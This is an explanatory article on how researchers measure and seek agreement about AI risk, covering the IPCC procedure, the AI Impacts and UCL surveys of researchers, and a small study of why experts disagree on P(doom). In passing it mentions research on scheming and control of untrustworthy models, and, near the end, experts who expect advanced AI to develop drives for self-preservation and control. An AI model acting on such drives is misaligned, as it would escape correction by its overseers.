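# How Researchers Seek Agreement on AI Risk, and Why Technical and Political Strategies Diverge

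## What counts as agreement in a field that studies risk

Research on AI risk covers the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does now and the harm it might do later. It ranges from biased decisions by software already used in hospitals and hiring offices to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers disagree about how dangerous these models and their successors are. Those who agree on the danger often disagree about how to respond. Some would pause development, while others would continue it and spend more on safeguards.

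Over the past decade, researchers, forecasters and governments have tried to measure, narrow or at least record this disagreement. They have polled computer scientists, run forecasting tournaments, asked experts for anonymous ratings over repeated rounds, held workshops, appointed panels to summarise the evidence, staged debates and gathered signatures. A headline can report any of these results as "experts agree". How informative that headline is depends on the kind of claim the experts agreed on and how they expressed their agreement.

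### Four kinds of claim

In computer security, it is an observed fact that AI systems have found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and anyone can check this against the software makers' records. "Attackers using such systems will black out a large city for a week within five years" is a forecast. "Faster progress in medicine does not justify even a small chance of such a blackout" is a value judgement. "Governments should forbid the release of such systems until software makers have had time to patch the flaws" is a recommended strategy.

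People who agree on one of these may still disagree on the next. Someone who expects the flaws to lead to the blackout must also believe that attackers will gain more from the technology than defenders, who can run the same systems on their own code and fix the flaws they find. Two people who put the chance of a blackout at 5 per cent may weigh it differently against the same models' benefits. And someone who accepts the forecast and finds the risk intolerable may still oppose the ban because they expect it to push development into another country.

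*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examined where opponents disagree about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme that has hosted many prominent AI researchers and executives. A set of language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the premises behind each, from episodes from 2018 to March 2026. The study classed premises as current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions or evaluations. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and marked the "root" divergences, which are disagreements that do not depend on any other. On existential risk, causal beliefs accounted on average for 40.1 per cent of the roots and forecasts for 25.7 per cent. Current facts made up 38.6 per cent of the premises but only 19.0 per cent of the roots, and evaluations made up 11.1 per cent of the roots.

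One pair in the study is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. LeCun thinks the danger is overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether new capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. The debate about AI companions is more about values and definitions, though the sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant. For example, a guest can accept that chatbots reduce loneliness but deny that relief from a machine counts as human connection.

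Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field. They also left 42.5 per cent of their evaluative premises unstated, which the models then had to infer, so the figure for values may be low partly because people don't bother to state them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the count included the inferred premises, and that opposing experts in a months-long joint study also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models.

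Their scheme doesn't separate recommendations from evaluations. It counts whether job losses call for urgent government action as an evaluation. Risk managers keep the two apart. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) borrow from risk management four responses to a risk that an organisation has already recognised: tolerate it, treat it by making changes that reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. A company could therefore accept the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that the risk of extinction from AI deserves global priority, and then decide to tolerate that risk for now. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had asked for a temporary halt, which is a form of the fourth response. Some scholars of science policy doubt that further research could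 settle such a choice.

### Three forms of agreement

In the simplest form of agreement, individual opinions happen to coincide. A pollster can measure this by asking each expert separately and counting the answers. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, the geographer Mike Hulme uses Steve Fuller's terms, calling a consensus "accidental" when independent beliefs converge and "essential" when a group reaches it by deliberating. Counting keeps every dissenter in the data, but readers mostly see the average. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and five put it at 39 per cent, the mean and median are both 20 per cent, a figure that none of the ten believes. The count also leaves out the experts' reasons and the views of those who didn't respond.

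Agreement on a negotiated text works differently. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, as Hulme summarises her, argues that a group can hold a claim collectively while its members privately believe different things. One signatory may think a sentence is too weak and another that it is too strong, yet both sign because they want a joint statement. Readers of the final text cannot see the objections that shaped it. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* quotes the journalist Ajit Niranjan on an example from talks on a summary of climate science. Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not make it into the summary.

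People who disagree about an answer may still agree on how to look for it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) gives the example of open models, which anyone can download and alter. Experts dispute how much danger openness adds, but they largely agree on measuring marginal risk, the danger beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. Such an agreement hides the dispute about how large the risk is. It can also hide a dispute about method, because the choice of baseline matters. Someone who fears that small increases in risk will slowly add up has good reason to object to a test that compares each release only with the previous one.

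### The climate panel as a model

Proposals for handling expert disagreement about AI often start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. It assesses published research but does none of its own, and it has completed six rounds of reports since 1990.

The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes how the panel produces a report. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the panel's scientific leadership picks the authors, looking for a spread of disciplines, regions and experience. The authors, in three working groups, write a first draft from the existing literature, and outside experts comment on the draft. Experts and governments then review a second draft at the same time, along with a first version of the summary for policymakers. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors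 have taken every comment into account. The sixth assessment received 206,478 comments, according to the IPCC's 2024 fact sheet on review. Authors answer comments on the first two drafts in writing, and the panel publishes both with the final report, so outsiders can look up how the authors responded to an objection.

The authors also share a vocabulary for doubt, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. For each finding, an author team judges the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). From these two judgements it derives a level of confidence, on five steps from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability. Where the team can estimate a probability, it uses a second scale:

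| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. They also warn that a group tends to converge on a view and then grow overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion begins.

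In the last step, approval, government delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors present, who can veto a change that misstates the science. Governments endorse the long chapters behind the summary more loosely, recognising the text as balanced without debating each sentence. The IPCC's 2024 fact sheet on approval calls this "acceptance". The IPCC's governing principles require all "best endeavours to reach consensus". If these fail, the panel must explain the differing views and, if a party asks, record them.

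Jim Skea, the panel's chair, gives examples of governments recording reservations in *Aspiring to consensus* (2025). In a 2007 summary, a sentence on the future share of nuclear power has the footnote "Austria could not agree with this statement." In 2018 the United States accepted a report on 1.5°C of warming but declared that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Dissenters can also write formal minority reports, but Hulme notes that they rarely do.

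The IPCC's consensus procedure has a known bias towards moderate estimates. The climate scientist James Hansen argued that the 2007 assessment projected too little sea-level rise because the need for consensus led its writers to discount new and still uncertain work on how ice sheets move. Bommasani draws a parallel with AI, where experts disagree most about the extreme risks. An AI panel that copied the IPCC closely could say least about those risks.

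The IPCC process is also slow. The sixth assessment ended in 2023, nine years after the fifth. Governments then failed at six consecutive meetings to settle the timetable for the seventh. In December 2026, they agreed a budget for the coming year but postponed the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The United Nations now also has a scientific panel on AI, though critics say it lacks comparable procedures.

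### Why AI is a harder subject

Climate scientists can draw on long temperature records and well-tested physics. There is no such record for the worst outcomes from AI. A forecaster would normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, but no machine has ever taken control of a civilisation, and people can argue indefinitely about which past cases are comparable. In the IPCC's rules, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell report authors to assign no confidence level where the processes are poorly known or hard to measure. They allow a probability to rest on expert judgement but expect high confidence behind it, a standard that few published probabilities of an AI catastrophe would meet.

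The systems researchers study also change within months. Developers replace their models so often that by the time a careful evaluation appears in a journal, hardly anyone may still use the system it describes. A nine-year gap between assessments would span many generations of models.

Researchers also have unequal access to the evidence. Developers can see how people use their models, how often the safeguards fail and what the unreleased systems can do, whereas outsiders see only what the companies publish. Bommasani points out that even basic information on what people use these models for remains very limited. Yet the field's leading conference, NeurIPS, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. One of the experts in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says, "The studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet."

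### Who takes part, and what they count as evidence

According to Hulme, the philosopher Boaz Miller holds that a consensus is a sign of knowledge only if the parties share standards of evidence, several lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the parties come from diverse social backgrounds. The study of AI risk has trouble meeting the first condition because it involves at least six communities that do not trust the same kinds of evidence, though some people belong to two or three of them.

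Machine learning academics place the most trust in controlled experiments that test a new method on a public benchmark and produce a score others can reproduce. Bommasani observes that they give less credit for literature surveys and for studies that pool earlier results, which is the work an assessment panel needs.

Staff at frontier laboratories rely heavily on tests of their own models. Their companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, mostly for cyber-attacks, loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards. Colleagues can rerun these tests, but outsiders often have to trust the results the company reports.

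AI safety researchers, some of whom work in AI laboratories, try to prevent harms that have not happened yet, so they give weight to theoretical arguments and to laboratory demonstrations of how a model might misbehave. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of this community by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and some risk that everyone would come to think alike.

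Researchers in AI ethics and the social sciences look more to people whom existing systems have harmed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which is sharply critical of the safety field, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 93.8 per cent relied on automated metrics, 1.1 per cent on data from human participants and 0.8 per cent on deployed systems. The 4,226 ethics papers also relied mostly on automated metrics (68.5 per cent), but a larger share relied on data from human participants (9.8 per cent) or on deployed systems (4.8 per cent).

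Silva and Oduro also found only 28 safety papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and the control of untrustworthy models, and they take this as a sign that the field neglects its own stated concerns. Their corpus is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because it leaves out company reports and forum posts, where a good deal of such work appears. The safety and ethics camps are divided more deeply over measurement. As Sætra and Danaher describe it, the safety camp is largely open to putting numbers on every risk, while many in the ethics camp think that choosing which risks to count is a political act. A survey that asks both camps for a probability therefore already assumes the safety camp's view of measurement.

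Forecasters care less about people's credentials than about their record on earlier questions. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, explains that forecasters like to start with comparable cases, for example by asking how long other research fields took to reach their goals. Their method suits questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a scored record on human extinction.

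Officials want evidence that they can write into a rule. A Biden administration executive order required developers to report safety tests on any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, because regulators can measure computation but not danger directly. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some call computation a poor proxy for risk, and others would use it only alongside more direct measures.

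## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey of opinion among AI researchers. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts published the results of the latest round in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

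One forecast from that round already looks far too late. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median answer was about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Researchers who publish in a field evidently can't always predict its progress, and the survey is more useful as a record of what they believe than as a guide to when AI will reach a milestone.

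### Who receives the survey, and what they see

Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the project writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading publication venues, rather than trying to judge who counts as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2016 round, which Grace and John Salvatier ran with three collaborators according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), had 352 respondents, and the 2022 round had 738. For 2023 the project added three more conferences and a journal and wrote to about 20,000 people. It heard from 2,778, a response rate of about 15 per cent and still the largest number of respondents in any round.

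The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 each and sends several reminders. It also tests its questions on volunteers who think aloud as they answer, so staff can hear how they interpret each question.

Each respondent follows a random path that includes only some of the questions, and most questions are shown to between 5 and 50 per cent of respondents. Most respondents did not answer the questions on extinction mainly because they never saw them. On average, 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. The random paths also let AI Impacts give two wordings of the same question to two otherwise similar groups. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that it comes from the question's wording and not its substance.

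### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

The 2023 survey had two kinds of question about catastrophe. In one, respondents supposed that machines could outperform people at every task, then assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. In the other, they directly estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This second question had three versions, and each person received one at random.

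| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| The same from any AI advance, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The 10 per cent figure is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be likelier than extinction by any route. No individual was inconsistent, because different people answered each version, but the narrower question doubled the median. Grace argues that researchers as a whole must put the general risk at 5 per cent or more, because even the restricted versions got 5 per cent or more. That follows if their answers are coherent, but the doubled median is a reason to doubt that they are. The answers are at least stable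 over time, as the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5 per cent in 2016.

News reports tend to give the median or the mean without explaining the difference. Suppose five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 5 per cent. The mean is the sum, 66, divided by five, or 13.2 per cent. If the most worried researcher moves from 50 to 90 per cent, the mean rises to 21.2 per cent and the median stays at 5 per cent.

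The real answers are lopsided in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 1,321 people answered the general extinction question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A journalist could therefore write "one in twenty" or "one in six" from the same data. The median describes the researcher in the middle of the field. The mean is the right figure for someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be correct, and it depends heavily on a large, worried minority. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

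In its short summary of the round, AI Impacts reports that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

"Extinction" also only loosely describes what respondents had in mind. The direct questions include permanent disempowerment, and the five-outcome question mentions extinction only as an example. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, since some respondents wrote in other disasters. A headline about a 5 per cent risk of human extinction therefore overstates what the researchers said.

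Despite their concern, most respondents did not favour slowing down. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 38.4 per cent chose faster progress, 34.7 per cent chose slower progress, and 26.9 per cent chose the current speed. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Only about a third chose slower progress even though this assumption removes the most common practical objection to a slowdown, that rivals would carry on.

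Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Its question was about frontier development, which is narrower than AI progress in general, so the two figures do not measure a trend.

### When machines will outperform people

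AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses two milestones for AI that could replace human work. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude roles such as jury service, where being human is part of the job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the first a very high bar because "every task" includes physical as well as intellectual work.

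| Milestone | 10% chance by (2023 round) | 50% chance by (2023 round) | 50% chance by (2022 round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply by 2047 should need little more to do every occupation. Yet the date for occupations is 69 years later. Different random samples of the same researchers answered the two questions, so most of the gap is probably a framing effect. One possible cause is that the occupations group first estimated dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. Picturing surgery may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

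The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Some respondents receive probabilities, such as 10 or 50 per cent, and estimate when an event will become that likely. Others receive periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and estimate the probability that it will happen in that time. The second group tends to give later forecasts. AI Impacts now gives each person one form throughout and combines the answers from both forms.

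A politician who wants urgency can accurately quote 2047, and one who wants to wait can accurately quote 2116, but either would leave out the survey's most important finding about timing, which is that the two question wordings produce such different dates. Changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical, so any bias the wording introduces was present in both 2022 and 2023. Between those years, the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years closer, and the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years closer.

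### How thousands of forecasts become one date

The year 2047 comes from combining the forecasts of the 1,714 people who answered the question about tasks. Suppose a researcher sees a 10 per cent chance of the milestone by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2090. An analyst fits a smooth rising curve, from a standard family called gamma distributions, as closely as possible to these three points. The curve gives a probability for every year, including years the researcher never considered. The analyst fits a curve for each respondent, then averages the heights of all the curves in each year. The average curve reaches 50 per cent in 2047.

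Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the 2023 data to examine these two steps, fitting a curve to each person and combining the curves. Both require judgement calls, and a small example shows how much the second can matter. Three researchers put the chance of the milestone by 2040 at 90, 50 and 1 per cent, an average of 47. For 2060 they say 97, 70 and 4 per cent, an average of 57. The average curve therefore crosses 50 per cent some years after 2040. If the analyst had instead asked each researcher when the chance would reach 50 per cent and taken the median date, the answer would have been 2040. The sceptic's low probabilities pull the average curve down in every year, but the median would be the same if the sceptic had given any other date after 2040.

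The first step matters most for distant dates. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance within 10 years and a 15 per cent chance within 20 has not said when the chance reaches 50 per cent, so that date depends on which family of curves is chosen. A figure such as 2116 depends partly on this extrapolation.

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* credits Adamczewski's work with several improvements on the original analysis, new charts, and open code that anyone can run on the data. Critics can now test a different way of combining the forecasts themselves. But better analysis cannot show which of two conflicting wordings captured what researchers think, or how the people who never replied would have answered.

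### The people who did not reply

About 85 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If their views differ from those of the respondents, the results suffer from non-response bias. Self-selection can shift such estimates considerably. Before a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, the audience's mean estimate for a similar question was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among the surveyed researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to changes in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

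In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much uneven response rates could have skewed the results. Roughly 40 per cent of respondents had given extinction or something similar at least a 10 per cent chance. He reckoned that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 20 per cent. For example, suppose 200 of 1,100 researchers are worried. If 30 per cent of the worried and 10 per cent of the other 900 reply, there will be 60 worried respondents and 90 others. The worried are then 40 per cent of respondents but only 18 per cent of the whole group. The overall response rate in this example is 14 per cent, close to the real one, so a reader could not detect the bias from the headline numbers.

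Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that a 15 per cent response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 per cent, but predicted about 10 per cent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so her other evidence is more relevant.

People decided whether to start the survey before seeing its questions about extinction, which first appear on the third page. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Grace calculates that the medians for extinction would still be 5 per cent even if everyone who dropped out was among the least worried, and another 5 per cent who were also unworried had skipped the second extinction question. Sceptics quitting partway therefore cannot explain the medians. The calculation cannot rule out bias from people who never started,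 because they outnumber the respondents by more than five to one.

AI Impacts looked for bias in who took part in its surveys. In 2022 it sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic difference in response. In 2023 it looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and those who did reply were more worried than average, so representing this group in proportion to its size would have raised the estimate of risk.

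The best check on self-selection uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was again 5 per cent. Someone who has thought little about a subject is unlikely to have joined a survey because of it. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called it a particular interest, which also limits how many committed safety researchers the sample can contain. This is good evidence that self-selection did not much distort the median. It is weaker evidence for the mean and for the share of respondents who gave a chance above 10 per cent, because both depend more on the very worried. Christiano's calculation was about that share.

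Some researchers do decline to take the surveys because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts let those who declined say why, and only twelve did. Two of them cited effects they expected such surveys to have. One mentioned advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other mentioned attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

The surveys also face a selection effect that sending more reminders cannot fix. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who doubt that AI will achieve much have less reason to spend a career publishing on it.

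### Leading questions and small numbers

A question that mentions human extinction may suggest the idea to respondents. Grace answers that half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction, and that four differently worded questions gave similar medians. But all four questions mention extinction, so they cannot show what researchers would have said if nobody had suggested it.

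A more specific version of the complaint is that people who are not used to probabilities write "5 per cent" when they mean "very unlikely". Karger and colleagues tested this in 2023. One group first read the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then gave its own estimates in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

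Grace doubts that this explains the survey's results. She argues that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would choose 5. She also knows of only one such experiment, and nobody has shown that the lower answers were more accurate. Her strongest point is that respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If 5 per cent were a mistake, further thought should have corrected it. But people who already fear a technology may be more likely to spend time thinking about it. Until someone repeats the lightning experiment on AI researchers, the survey is better evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the risk than it is for any particular percentage.

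### Forecasting skill and the choice of subject

Critics also object that AI researchers have no valid basis for predicting the future of AI. Grace largely agrees. She writes that the researchers' forecasts vary so widely that individual answers must be fairly inaccurate on average, and that readers should treat the results as rough estimates. She defends asking researchers anyway, for two reasons. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey refuted this, whether or not the worried researchers are right. Second, governments have to guess at a technology's harms whether they regulate it or leave it alone.

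Progress since 2024 suggests that the researchers' date of 2047 is too late and 2116 much too late. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, though they did better than superforecasters. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies had expected too much, and then only slightly. These results do not show that 5 per cent is too low. A researcher can misjudge how soon machines will match people and still be right about how dangerous they would be, although an earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare.

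Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey in connection with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Critics say the movement's interest in speculative futures distracts from the discrimination, loss of privacy and erosion of labour rights that AI already causes.

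Grace says there is little incentive to distort the survey to please funders, because money for this work has been easy to find. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce the bias on purpose. This answers the charge of rigging, but critics mainly object to where the survey directs attention, and even an honest survey can lead news coverage to focus on its most alarming question.

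The 2023 questionnaire also covered nearer harms, and journalists could have led with those answers. It listed eleven worrying scenarios for the next 30 years, and at least a third of respondents thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents could express concern about every scenario, however, so their answers don't show what worried them most. When researchers at University College London asked for a single main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk.

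## Surveys that asked other questions or other people

University College London (UCL) ran the survey behind that 3 per cent in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who report it in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, believe it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Its result seems to contradict the AI Impacts survey, whose median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent. Smaller studies of "AI experts" have produced more alarming figures than either. Of 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, 20 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. In early 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields was a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century.

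These results can all be true at once, because the people who ran the studies put different questions to different groups.

### What researchers wrote in a blank box

No list of the world's AI researchers exists, so the UCL team built one. They collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language, dated January 2020 to February 2024, from an online repository where researchers post work before peer review. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team picked 99,516 authors at random and sent each an invitation and two reminders, but offered no payment. They preferred the repository to a journal database because researchers in companies use it too. It also covers people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI, so the sample is broader than AI Impacts' sample.

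The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. After removing unfinished surveys and those without a ticked consent box, the team had 4,260 responses, from 4.3 per cent of the people invited. Non-response bias could therefore be greater than in the AI Impacts surveys, and O’Donovan and colleagues assume there was some. The survey was only in English, and 8 per cent of those who named a country worked in China. About three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

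The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 written answers. Software for grouping texts by topic did not help, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drafted 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer to up to three. The main coder, Ananya Karanam, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories, but argues in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that hand coding is better at catching nuance.

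Respondents mentioned malicious use most often (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 per cent of respondents mentioning it, sometimes alongside another worry. The percentages for all the categories add up to about 137, which means that many answers fell into more than one.

The ranking also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), which concerns whether AI follows human values, "advanced AI" (2.0) and "disempowerment" (1.0). Together with existential risk, these would make up 10.4 per cent of answers if none was counted twice, about the same as malicious use. But the coders also divided researchers' main worry, which is what people will do with AI. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse,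 overuse or uncritical use, so this remains the main worry however the answers are grouped.

Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific case, so it is harder to tell how severe a misuse they had in mind. Someone who wrote "bad actors" may have been thinking of fake product reviews or an engineered pandemic.

### Why 3 per cent and 5 per cent are compatible

The UCL figure is a share of people, while the AI Impacts figure is a typical respondent's probability estimate. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 per cent, and all think it certain that AI will flood elections with false stories. A pollster who asks them for the probability of extinction will get a median of 5 per cent, but one who asks for their greatest worry may find that all 100 name elections, and could report that extinction is nobody's main concern. Conversely, a person who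 thinks extinction is a one-in-a-thousand chance may still name it as their greatest worry, because nothing else would be as bad.

UCL's question has one clear advantage over those of AI Impacts because it did not mention extinction. Few respondents raised the subject themselves. This is good evidence that extinction is not what most researchers think of first, but not that they consider the risk negligible, since someone who answers "jobs" hasn't said what they think about extinction.

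O'Donovan and colleagues also call the result a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative risks, and argue that policymakers should work on harms the public already cares about. Their survey is evidence of what researchers prioritize, but whether those priorities are right depends on how likely and how bad the neglected risks are. The team chose not to ask for probabilities because, they argue, such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and a single number hides both their uncertainty and their differences. The failed forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys support the first objection. But a question that lets respondents give only one worry also hides much of what they think.

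In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarised in the UCL paper, 40.9 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. In UCL's own survey, 87 per cent of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater.

Beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, made a larger difference. In UCL's survey, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, although the team did not define the term. About 5 per cent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much keener to develop AI as quickly as possible and, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, more inclined to see greater benefits than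 risks. Different people within this group may hold these views, but researchers who expect very powerful AI clearly don't necessarily want less of it.

In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This, too, is compatible with calling AGI inevitable, because a researcher who doubts current approaches may expect someone to find a better one.

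### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Some researchers may be unconcerned because they have never come across the arguments for concern. Severin Field explored this possibility in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of those on the list had published at NeurIPS. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

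Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point agreement scale. Field drew the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The most popular statement, which 78 per cent agreed with, was that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. It set no threshold for "catastrophic". Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two shares total 121 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and that engineers should still take care, but a headline about the 78 per cent would make that person sound alarmed.

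Field identifies two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Field infers the clusters from correlations between answers. The same correlations would appear if respondents lay along one scale from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle, so the study does not show that experts belong to two separate camps.

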